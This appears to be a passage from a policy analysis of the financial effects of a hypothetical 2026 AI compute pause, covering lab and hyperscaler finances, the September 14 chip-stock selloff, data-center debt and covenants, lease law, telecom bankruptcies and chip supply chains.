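Some observers have wondered whether the labs have a financial motive for wanting to slow down. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, writes that labs must pay for successive research cycles while securing enough infrastructure for fast-growing demand, and that a coordinated slowdown could give them "financial breathing room". Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure prompted the September appeals.

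The argument assumes that all labs cut research together, so that they all save money and none falls behind. A lab that cuts research alone saves money at first but later loses customers to a rival with a better model. In the OpenAI example, the saving could be as much as $6.25 billion a quarter, more than half of the company's loss.

Even in this best case, where the lab can stop paying rent on its research chips, it loses $4.7 billion a quarter and needs outside money. Investors have covered such losses because they expect much better models to earn much more. A pause would delay that income, so a lab raising money during one would have to persuade investors to wait.

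The September appeals offer a little evidence on whether they would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that the company would likely wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026), however, reports that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had obtained an $11.87 billion loan for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought. The banks may well have agreed to the loan before the appeals, and it would cover OpenAI's losses for only a little more than three months at their third-quarter rate.

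The Chinese lab Z.AI (Zhipu) announced a $5 billion fundraising on the same weekend. Its shares fell 9.08 percent in Hong Kong the following Monday, according to *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). So investors were still providing money, at a somewhat lower valuation. But none of these companies had stopped training, and raising money during an enforced halt would be much harder.

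### Anthropic's twenty days off the market

A US government order in June 2026 interrupted sales at Anthropic, a leading AI lab. The order covered the company's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Parekh says it came days after Amodei asked the government to block dangerous AI. The order followed a report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) that outside experts said worked on every frontier model.

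Parekh's account is about the order and its politics, so the financial damage has to be estimated. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing for the full twenty days, it would have lost at most about 22 percent of a quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the order covered only the strongest models and many customers pay by the month or year.

Some customers must have tried competitors, since a business that pays by use can often switch quickly to another lab's model. It is unclear how many stayed away afterward. In this respect, the withdrawal was worse for Anthropic than a general pause of the same length would have been, because OpenAI's models were still available at first.

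One sign that Anthropic kept its access to investors is that in mid-September it was reportedly still on schedule to list on the Nasdaq that autumn, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). This fits the waiting hypothesis, but Anthropic's models went back on sale after three weeks. Investors would see a company very differently if it had been shut for a year with rent due throughout.

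### Hyperscalers can stop building

Hyperscalers are in a much stronger position than labs. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks a slowdown could even benefit them. He told *Fortune* that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centers if AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slows, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

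Revenue could then keep rising while capital expenditure fell, which would leave the companies with more cash. Luria compares this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged after the pandemic when it cut back on building warehouses and kept using the ones it had. Companies that sell the equipment or depend on continued construction, such as Nvidia and CoreWeave, would lose out.

The comparison with Amazon works for a pause that stops training and lets inference continue. Amazon could keep earning from its existing warehouses because they were still full of goods. The comparison works less well for a 90 percent cut in all compute, because hyperscalers would also have to idle most of their existing data centers, as if Amazon had had to close nine out of ten warehouses.

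A hyperscaler's cash flow might still rise if it stopped building data centers. Each quarter, a hypothetical hyperscaler earns $25 billion from its other businesses and $15 billion from AI data centers after running costs, and spends $35 billion on building more, which leaves $5 billion. If it stops building and its existing data centers keep running, it has $40 billion left. If its AI income also falls by 90 percent, it has $26.5 billion left, still more than five times as much as before the pause.

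In general, a company's cash flow rises if it can stop more spending than it loses in AI income. Companies that are expanding quickly are likely to meet this condition, because much of their spending is on data centers that don't earn anything yet. They couldn't stop all of it at once, because they would have signed chip contracts and would have sites under construction. If the invented company had to continue half of its building, it would have $9 billion left over under the 90 percent cut, which is still an improvement.

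Cash flow isn't the same as profit, however. Companies would have spent heavily on chips they couldn't use, and those chips would lose value every month. Hyperscalers that have invested in labs could also lose money on those stakes. Google's and Meta's other businesses would be at risk too, because both companies rely on AI to choose which advertisements people see. Whether a 90 percent cut would apply to those systems would depend on how the order defined AI.

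Hyperscalers would survive a pause and could start buying chips again as soon as it ended, which would shorten the delay. But Luria's argument also means that they would best protect their shareholders by not adding compute during the pause, which would lengthen the delay. In the calculations based on Gan's model, this raises the delay caused by a 12-month pause from 5.2 months to 12, and another year without added compute after the pause raises it to 19.1 months.

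### The market on September 14, 2026

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, fell 5.86 percent on Monday, September 14, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and other AI leaders backed it. It was the index's biggest drop since July 1. All 30 stocks fell, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), a Chinese market report. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell only 0.5 percent.

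Most of the American closing prices in the table come from *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Yicai (第一财经). The SoftBank figure comes from Choe's Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the CoreWeave figure from 格隆汇's *美股异动丨CoreWeave盘前续跌1% 伯恩斯坦料其是受“AI放缓”影响最大的公司之一* (2026). The Korean figures are from Caixin, and Arm's is from the same report as the chip index. Unlike the others, the last row shows late-morning prices, which are from Roytburg.

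| Group | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.77%, Arm −9.74% |
| Memory makers | Samsung −4.05%, Micron −5.25%, SK Hynix −6.25% |
| Chip-making machines | ASML −7.25% |
| Investor in OpenAI | SoftBank −10.7% |
| Neocloud | CoreWeave −6.75% |
| Hyperscalers and Meta, late morning | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta about +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |

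The pattern mostly fits Luria's argument. Companies that sell equipment for data centers fell, and most of the companies that buy it rose. Alphabet and Meta probably held their gains to the close, because their S&P sector, communication services, finished the day up 2.79 percent, according to Xinhua. But the hyperscalers' gains were small and not immediate. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were all down about 1 percent before the market opened, and Amazon was still down later in the morning, although Luria's reasoning applies to it too.

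Shares of equipment and memory makers fell further than Nvidia's. Investors may have thought a slowdown would most hurt the far end of the supply chain, where factories depend on customers planning years ahead. Or those shares may have fallen further only because they had become more expensive. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) favors the second explanation for memory companies, whose share prices reflected some of the highest expectations in the market. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had signaled any change in its capital plans or training budgets.

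### Oil, interest rates and a delayed share sale

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. In the morning, Brent crude oil neared $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate that Wednesday. Higher interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies.

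These pressures probably explain little of the gap between chip companies and other companies. Oil ended the day only 1 percent higher, and the bond yield closed at 4.98 percent, up from 4.96 on Friday. Choe reports that more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Software companies are also sensitive to interest rates, yet Autodesk gained 7.8 percent and Intuit 5.5 percent. Both had fallen earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their customers, so a slowdown in AI would help them.

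Cybersecurity shares did even better. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12 and 14 percent, the Austrian press agency APA reported in *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, and some investors were evidently reacting to that danger as well as to his proposed slowdown.

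SoftBank's 10.7 percent loss should not count as purely a reaction to the calls for a slowdown. Analysts cited in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) link it to Altman's statement that OpenAI would not go public that year. The delay would keep SoftBank from turning part of its OpenAI stake into cash, whether or not AI development slowed.

Nvidia's shares had also been falling already. Yicai reports that they lost 8.32 percent over the five trading days that ended on September 14. Excluding that day's 3.36 percent drop, they fell about 5.1 percent in the four trading days before Amodei's essay appeared. The essay could not have contributed to that earlier fall, but worries about safety may have done so too, since the departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was warning during those days that AI could kill everyone.

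### What analysts made of it

Luria doubted that the labs were slowing down. They had not announced a halt to training, and Luria thought that either everyone races or everyone agrees to slow down. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, doubted that a slowdown would reduce spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Ives argued, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up. Ives also pointed out that China was not slowing down, which Z.AI's new $5 billion supports.

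Ives and Luria would both expect Meta's shares to rise, Luria because Meta could spend less and Ives because it could keep spending while the leaders wait. The share price alone can't show which argument investors believed. Ives's argument also depends on the slowdown being voluntary and limited to a few companies, since an enforced pause on everyone would give Meta no chance to catch up.

Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much about chip makers. They argued that slowing down is different from pausing, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, with more of it now coming from inference. However, according to the Chinese outlet Gelonghui, Bernstein thought slower training could hurt data-center developers and neoclouds, with CoreWeave possibly among the worst affected. The two views are compatible because customers waiting for inference chips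 may sustain Nvidia's sales without needing CoreWeave's data centers.

Bernstein's case for the chip makers is a good argument against panic over a ban on training, but it doesn't apply to a 90 percent cut in compute, which would stop most inference as well as training.

APA reports that Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS did not expect a massive slowdown, since leading labs had recently started large new infrastructure investments. But Arcuri still saw a considerable new risk for chip companies, because their expected results already depended on a very favorable scenario for construction. By that reasoning, a pause that merely stopped chip orders from growing would be enough to hurt share prices.

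### Why a bad day for shares can't measure a pause

The change in a share price roughly equals the change in the probability of a pause multiplied by the loss if the pause happens, so very different beliefs about a pause can produce the same fall. Nvidia's 3.36 percent fall could mean that investors thought a pause would halve the company's value and had become about 7 percentage points more likely. It could equally mean that they expected a 10 percent loss from a pause and thought a pause had become about 34 points more likely.

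Investors also had in mind a much milder measure than a compute pause. Amodei wanted training to continue, and President Trump had already rejected even a slowdown. Hyperscalers' shares, which rose on talk of a slowdown that would let the companies keep using their data centers, might well fall on news of an order to switch them off.

An actual halt would reduce cloud companies' rental income, which talk of a halt does not. After several months without that income, a cloud company might miss a loan payment, and its lenders might then refuse to finance other companies. Share prices can reflect the risk of such a chain of events in advance, but only if investors already think it likely enough to matter.

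Share prices are also an imperfect guide to the delay, even when they accurately reflect the financial effects. A chip company could lose half its market value while keeping all its engineers and production lines, or preserve most of its value by closing a factory that would take years to replace.

### The following weeks

Alarm over the essay faded quickly, at least in the wider market. CoreWeave was up more than 4 percent early on September 16, and the S&P 500 reached a record high on October 6, about three weeks after the selloff.

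AI companies' shares then fell much further for other reasons. On October 14 CoreWeave lost about 15.5 percent, Oracle 8.8 percent and the neocloud Nebius about 10 percent, according to 金融界's *美国9月CPI同比上涨3.7%，AI股遭抛售* (2026). Concern about CoreWeave's debt caused the falls, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*. CoreWeave's fall that day was more than twice its fall on September 14. It lost 25.2 percent over the whole week and another 0.4 percent the following Monday, when the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.1 percent, as EconoTimes reports in *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff*.

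Something closer to the situation Luria had described happened on October 30, when signals about future spending from Microsoft and Alphabet unsettled investors. By midday, CoreWeave was down 11 percent and Nebius 9 percent (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*). Although no government had ordered a pause, the possibility that the largest buyers of computing power would spend less hurt the neoclouds more than the slowdown appeals had.

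By November 6, CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost roughly half their value in a month (Thoelcke, 2026, *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*). CoreWeave fell another 12.23 percent on December 4 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes*). If a pause began in December 2026, investors would therefore already doubt that the neoclouds could pay their debts, even with their chips in use and customers wanting more.

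## Debt on data centers and chips

Neoclouds are only some of the borrowers financing AI. Who would take the loss in a pause depends on who borrowed the money and what lenders can claim if payments stop.

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The estimate adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt, which means much of the total is money the companies have promised to spend but have not yet borrowed.

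### Who owes the money

The simplest form of borrowing is a corporate bond, which a company repays out of its whole income, so someone who holds a Microsoft bond has little reason to care whether a particular data center is running. Hyperscalers sold over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements note *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026. Most of the 2025 bonds run for more than five years, so few of them would fall due during a pause.

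Hyperscalers also borrow through project companies, which exist only to own a data center. At Meta's $30 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana, the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 percent of the project company and Meta owns 20 percent. Private lenders hold the company's debt, and Meta has agreed to buy the computing capacity. Meta has also given a guarantee of up to $28 billion on the site's future value, SoftwareSeni reports. Under such a guarantee, Meta would have to pay the difference if it left and the site was worth less than the agreed amount. The BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

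Long leases are a third source of obligations. The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-center lease payments at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. A builder can show such a lease to a bank and borrow against the rent. (These leases probably overlap with the Bank of England's $4 trillion, so the two figures should not be added together.)

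Smaller companies rely more on private credit, which is lending by investment funds that negotiate directly with the borrower. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, put private credit to AI-related firms at over $200 billion. The average loan was $169 million over 4.7 years, with an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark. Lenders held collateral on 46 percent of the loans. The AI-related firms include some big-data and cloud software companies, so not all of this money paid for chips.

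Some lenders take the chips themselves as security. The AI lab xAI, now part of SpaceX, borrowed $5 billion in June 2025. If it defaults, the lenders may take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to other AI companies until they are repaid (McNulty, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, 2026). This kind of lending may soon grow a great deal. In August 2026, Nvidia announced agreements in principle with six financial firms for platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion over time (Makhana Mornings, *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?*, 2026).

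Many of these debts depend on the same few customers. Myers West's testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, lists OpenAI's commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave. A lender that has spread its money across these four companies may still depend on OpenAI's payments.

### How fast the security loses value

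Chips are awkward security for a loan because better ones keep coming out. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Computing speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that AI uses heavily, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled only every 5.03 years, so a dollar buys twice as much computing about every two years. If customers don't mind which chip does their computing, an existing chip should lose half its value about every two years.

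The halving rule ignores running costs, which make the fall in a chip's earnings steeper. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates the cost of moving a petabyte from a chip's memory, the step that limits how fast a model can generate text. A paid-off H100 costs about 5.4 cents per petabyte to run. A new machine costs 17.4 cents per petabyte if bought in 2026, including its purchase price, and 7.2 cents if bought in 2029, provided memory prices return to normal. If rents follow the cost of the newest machines, the H100 earns 12 cents per petabyte above its running costs in 2026 and 1.8 cents in 2029, a fall of 85 percent. The halving rule would give a fall of about 65 percent over the same three years.

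High memory prices currently raise the value of old chips by making new ones more expensive. A deep pause would probably end this effect by reducing demand for memory. Loans made in 2026 would then be at risk of default, because the borrowers bought chips at peak prices and those chips would be idle.

A ban on producing AI chips would instead protect lenders' collateral, and might even raise its value, because existing chips would still earn rent and no better ones would arrive to compete with them. Of the possible measures, this one would probably harm lenders the least, although it would harm chip factories the most.

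Accountants usually assume AI hardware lasts four to six years. Buildings and power connections last much longer, but Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of a new data center's cost and the building the rest.

### How a loan fails

Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion at 10 percent interest over five years and uses it to help buy $1.25 billion of chips. These terms are close to the private-credit average if the benchmark rate is about 4 percent. The yearly payment is:

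$1 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) = $264 million

The neocloud rents out the chips for $400 million a year, which leaves $136 million for electricity, staff and profit after debt payments. Then the government cuts AI compute by 90 percent and the rent falls to $40 million. The neocloud is $224 million a year short of its debt payments, before paying for electricity or staff.

The lender would probably step in before the first missed payment. Loans like this usually have conditions, called covenants, and a common one requires the borrower's income to stay above some multiple of its loan payments. If the multiple is 1.2, the neocloud breaches the covenant once its rental income drops below $317 million, a fall of only 21 percent. A ban that covered only training might cause a fall that large if labs put their research chips on the rental market.

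After a breach, the lender can typically demand the whole loan back at once. The neocloud can't pay, so the lender seizes the chips or the company that owns them. Normally the lender would then find another tenant, but in a compute pause the same order stops every possible tenant from using more chips.

The chips would still be worth something to a buyer who could wait. A buyer who was sure the pause would end in two years and wanted a 10 percent annual return could pay about 41 percent of the original price. Any doubt about the end date would lower that price. McNulty adds that a cluster's value depends on the team that knows how to run it. Data-center chips in use fail at roughly 9 percent a year, and a lender who takes over a cluster after its engineers have left may not know which parts work.

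The table shows how the lender's position changes, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that the chips may run again on that date and that their value has halved every two years.

| Time since the loan | Owed if payments continue | Owed if the lender gets only $40 million a year | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| One year | 836 | 1,060 | 884 |
| Two years | 656 | 1,126 | 625 |

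Normally the debt falls about as fast as the chips lose value, so the lender is never very exposed. In a pause, the chips keep losing value while the debt grows. After two years, the lender is short by about $500 million.

Some borrowers could still make their loan payments after a 90% cut in rent. SpaceX now rents the first Colossus cluster to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka. After such a cut, the rent would be about $1.5 billion a year. A $5 billion loan on the terms of the example would cost $1.32 billion a year, leaving little to run the site. Whether a company can make its payments therefore depends as much on how much it has borrowed per dollar of rent as on how far the rent falls.

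### When the law forbids using what a tenant has rented

Whether the rent falls depends partly on the contract. A cloud company that has promised working computing power can't lawfully deliver it during a pause, and its customer usually doesn't have to pay for what it doesn't get. A tenant that has leased a building or machines is in a weaker position, because it already has them and paying rent is still legal even if switching on the machines is not. Equipment leases often contain a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the tenant to pay whatever happens.

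Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control, such as a government order, prevent it from doing what it promised. But these clauses often do not excuse a party from paying money it owes.

*National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981) gives some idea of how judges might see a pause. An English local authority had closed the only road to a warehouse for about 20 months during a ten-year lease. The House of Lords ruled that the tenant still owed rent, largely because the closure was short compared with the lease. A two-year pause during a 15-year data-center lease looks very similar.

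The other case went better for the tenant. A restaurant in Illinois stopped paying rent in 2020 after the governor closed restaurant dining rooms because of the coronavirus pandemic. The force majeure clause in its lease covered government orders. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group*, the bankruptcy court excused part of the rent but held that the restaurant owed at least 25 percent, since it could still have used about a quarter of its space to prepare takeaway food. By this logic, a tenant allowed to run a tenth of its chips might owe a tenth of its rent.

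Neither argument would help a neocloud with its own lender, because a ban on running chips wouldn't make it illegal to repay a loan. The neocloud's customers could easily be excused from paying it while it still had to repay the lender on schedule.

Hyperscalers can get out of their data center commitments more easily than neoclouds can. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS's annual report describes long leases with exit clauses, so some tenants could leave a data center and its owner would bear the loss. Leaving would be expensive for a hyperscaler that has also given a guarantee, as Meta has for its Hyperion data center. Hyperion's lenders are therefore much safer than lenders to a neocloud with the same chips.

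### New owners and frightened lenders

Chips remain usable after their owner goes bankrupt. If a new owner bought the example's cluster for $300 million after the pause and borrowed the whole price on the same terms, it would owe its lender only $79 million a year, so it could make a profit at rents that bankrupted the previous owner. The machines would be back in use soon after the ban ended, perhaps with a delay of some months for repairs and hiring operators.

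The danger to AI progress is that lenders who have lost money will refuse to finance new data centers. According to the earlier calculations, a year without new chips would delay AI far more than losing some existing machines.

Cheap secondhand chips could also discourage new construction, even if lenders were willing to fund it. Matsuoka estimates that in 2026 a new machine costs 3.2 times as much per unit of work as a paid-off H100. An owner who bought chips at a bankruptcy sale would have nearly the same advantage as one who had paid them off. New construction would be profitable only once customers wanted more computing than the old chips could supply. That might happen almost immediately after a pause, since demand exceeded supply before it.

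Lenders could also protect themselves by charging more. If, after one pause, they saw a one-in-ten chance each year of another and expected it to cost them half of a loan, they would want about five extra percentage points of interest. Raising the rate from 10 to 15 percent increases the payment on $1 billion from $264 million to $298 million a year, which a neocloud with $400 million in rent could probably still afford. This gives the waiting hypothesis some support, but only if lenders treat another pause as a risk they can price. A fund whose investors have just lost money may be unable to raise more, whatever interest it charges.

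Even a complete refusal to lend would not stop all construction. According to Newswav, the Bank of England reported in December 2025 that large technology firms were expected to fund about half of their AI infrastructure with their own cash and the rest from outside, mostly with debt. Neoclouds and the property developers that build data centers on short-term loans don't have that cash to fall back on. Roytburg (2025) reports in *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal warns* that Alex Davis, who runs the investment firm Disruptive, was already expecting a "significant financing crisis" among these developers in 2027 or 2028. A pause in those years would come just as many of them needed to renew their loans.

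### What happened to the telecom companies

The telecom collapse after 2000 is the best available test of these two effects. Some telecom equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their equipment. One customer, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent, an equipment maker, refused to lend it more. IDT, another telecom company, bought Winstar's main assets that December for about $42.5 million, a tiny fraction of what they had cost to build.

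Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cable under several oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, but its network kept running. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million in December 2003, and the network operator Level 3 bought the entire company in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt.

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with over $100 billion in assets on its books, a figure inflated by accounting fraud. It emerged in April 2004 as MCI, having cut its debt from roughly $41 billion to about $6 billion. Verizon bought it in January 2006 for about $8.5 billion.

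These cases strongly support the idea that equipment remains in use after its original owners fail. Investors and lenders lost tens of billions of dollars, and the cables went to companies that could afford to use them.

Telecom capital expenditure had fallen by about 60 percent by 2002, on Marciniak's figures. The industry association USTelecom, which counts a somewhat different set of companies, put investment at $102.4 billion in 2022 and called it the highest in 21 years. In dollars unadjusted for inflation, the industry took about two decades to return to the spending of the boom.

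Lenders were only partly responsible for the drop in telecom investment. In 2002 most long-distance fiber carried no traffic, and engineers were learning to send much more data through each strand, so even a willing lender had little reason to finance another cable. The telecom record shows that investment can stay low for years after a crash, but not how long lenders' fear would have kept it low if customers had wanted more capacity.

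An AI pause would differ on this point in a way that favors recovery, but the faster aging of chips works against it. Replacing the electronics at each end of an old fiber cable lets it carry far more data, so Global Crossing's network lost little physical usefulness during its two years in bankruptcy. At the halving rate, a cluster of chips would lose half its value in that time and three quarters in four years. New owners would get working machines but would soon need to borrow again to replace them.

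### Beyond the AI industry

A wave of defaults would also affect banks, insurers and pension funds, because insurers and pension funds invest in private-credit funds, and banks lend to those funds and to data-center project companies. The FSB, an international body that monitors financial risks, notes that private credit is untested in a prolonged downturn. The BIS's annual report also raises the possibility that borrowers have pledged the same asset several times. If so, lenders would rush to seize the chips instead of quietly renegotiating, since a lender who waited might find that another had already taken them.

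Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability moderate in January 2026. By June the BIS as a whole was more worried, and its annual report warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to Constantin (2026) in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread.

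Two facts suggest that the damage would be smaller than in 2008. AI-related loans make up only about 5 percent of the average private-credit fund, so a fund that lost half of that money would lose 2.5 percent of its loans. And in one week in November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value without much effect on other markets. However, those companies' customers were still paying their bills that week. A pause would stop some borrowers from repaying their loans, which a fall in share prices doesn't do.

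The loss of construction spending might matter more than the loans. Myers West told the Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is a little over 2 percent of American GDP, though they spend some of it abroad and import many of the chips. Aldasoro and colleagues find that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small compared with the economy. A pause would end construction more abruptly than a change in investor sentiment would, possibly while interest rates were already high.

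### Suspended payments and public guarantees

A government that ordered a pause could also order lenders to wait for repayment. Private-credit funds are fairly well placed to wait, because their investors have usually committed their money for four to eight years and only one or a few lenders have to agree on each loan. Many lenders might wait without an order, since they would gain very little by seizing chips that nobody is allowed to run.

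But interest would keep accruing. In the example, the neocloud owes $1,126 million after a two-year pause. Repaying that over the next five years would cost $297 million a year, which it could afford if its old tenant came back at $400 million a year. If it had to find a new tenant for its two-year-old chips, it might get only $200 million a year, and it would then default after the pause instead of during it. Suspending loan payments would work much better if the government also kept customers' contracts in force and extended them by the length of the pause.

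The government could instead pay only the interest that rent doesn't cover, which would stop the debt from growing. This would cost $60 million a year for each $1 billion of loans, while paying the whole shortfall would cost $224 million. If all $200 billion of private credit to AI-related firms were in the same position, which is a considerable exaggeration, the two policies would cost about $12 billion and $45 billion a year.

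A public guarantee costs nothing until a borrower defaults. If the neocloud in the example defaulted and the government had promised to cover 80 percent of the lender's $500 million loss, taxpayers would pay about $400 million. Such guarantees would probably keep private lenders in the market, but they would also rescue careless lenders. Myers West urges Congress to prevent a bailout of the AI industry, which she argues is already under way. A fair reply is that the government would be responsible for a pause, unlike a burst bubble. But losses from the two would be hard to separate in practice, because a neocloud that was about to fail anyway would blame the pause.

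Guaranteeing new loans after the pause would shorten the delay more than rescuing old ones, since new loans pay for new chips. It would also leave existing lenders with their losses. But governments might struggle to afford either. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing their capacity to respond to shocks, and a guarantee is worth less if the government may be unable to pay. A government that wanted to delay AI as long as possible might also choose to do neither, because lenders' fear would already be slowing investment.

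## Chip factories, memory makers and equipment suppliers

Companies would have little use for new loans after a pause if they couldn't buy chips, which were already scarce in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says chip production limits how fast AI computing can grow, because chipmakers need years to add capacity. A deep pause would end the shortage at first, since few companies would order chips they couldn't run. The shortage would probably return after the pause, and its severity would depend on what chipmakers had done with their factories in the meantime.

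### Where a cancelled order goes

Suppose a cloud company cancels an order for 100,000 chips because a pause forbids running them. The chip designer, say Nvidia, takes the first loss, because it has already promised to buy memory, packaging and wafers (the silicon discs on which a foundry prints chips). At the end of October 2025, Nvidia had about $50 billion in such commitments. Normally it would sell the chips to the next customer in line, but in a global pause it could only store them or pay its suppliers to stop.

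Chip suppliers can't stop production at once. A leading-edge wafer spends three to five months in the factory and spoils if it waits too long between some steps. In a pause, a foundry would probably finish most of the wafers it had begun but start no new ones, so chips would keep coming for months. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, current production adds to it at an annual rate of about 92 percent (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92). Four more months at that rate would add about 30 percent to the stock.

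The table gives approximate industry lead times and the other products each stage could turn to.

| Stage | Usual time from order to delivery | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | Two to three years | Engineers can design other chips |
| Printing logic wafers | Three to five months | Phone, PC and server processors |
| Advanced packaging | One to two months | Some server and networking chips |
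| High-bandwidth memory | More than six months | Ordinary memory, but only on the wafer lines |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine | 12 to 18 months, plus installation | Any leading-edge chip |
| New factory | Three to four years | Depends on the machines inside |

Memory chips usually take longer to make than logic chips, and packaging needs both. If the whole supply chain ran empty during a pause, the first new AI processors would arrive roughly seven to nine months after production restarted. Stored memory would shorten the wait.

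Equipment makers could lose most of their orders even if chip output only stopped growing. Suppose chipmakers expand capacity by 40 percent a year and replace 5 percent of their machines. For every 100 machines in place, they buy 45 new ones. If they stop expanding but keep every existing line running, they buy only 5, and equipment makers' sales fall by 89 percent. This could be one reason ASML's shares fell further than Nvidia's in September.

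ASML could survive such a drop for a while. It ended 2025 with about €39 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales, and it earns roughly a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrading machines customers already own. But customers could ask to postpone deliveries. ASML relies on single suppliers for some parts, such as Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. Both have large businesses outside chipmaking, and neither has outside shareholders demanding quick cuts, so they could probably keep their specialists.

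### Phones, cars and ordinary memory

A foundry line that makes AI chips can also make phone processors that use the same process. The foundry has to change the masks, the patterned plates that define a chip's circuits, but it can leave most of its machines in place. But phone makers wouldn't double their orders just because TSMC had spare capacity. In mid-2025, TSMC earned about 60 percent of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, and less than 30 percent from smartphones. Lower wafer prices might lead some phone and PC companies to adopt newer processes early, which would replace some of the lost AI orders.

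Carmakers would help even less. Most of their chips are made on older processes with larger circuits. The main exceptions are the processors in driver-assistance systems. Moving a car chip to a new line means redesigning it and repeating its safety tests.

Memory makers have a better alternative. High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory use similar wafers, so a maker can switch wafer lines between them within a few months. But it can't easily find another use for the machines that drill connections through the chips and stack them.

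High-bandwidth memory needs roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. If a quarter of all memory wafers went to AI and makers switched them back to ordinary memory, its supply would rise by a third. Phone and PC makers, who have been short of memory in 2026, would welcome this at first. But data centers also buy large amounts of ordinary memory, and those orders would stop at the same time, so the shortage could soon become a glut.

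Packaging lines are the hardest to reuse, but they are much cheaper and quicker to build than a wafer factory. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for the main type of AI packaging each year from 2023 to 2025. Closing some packaging lines would therefore do less lasting damage than closing a plant that makes logic wafers.

### What an idle factory costs

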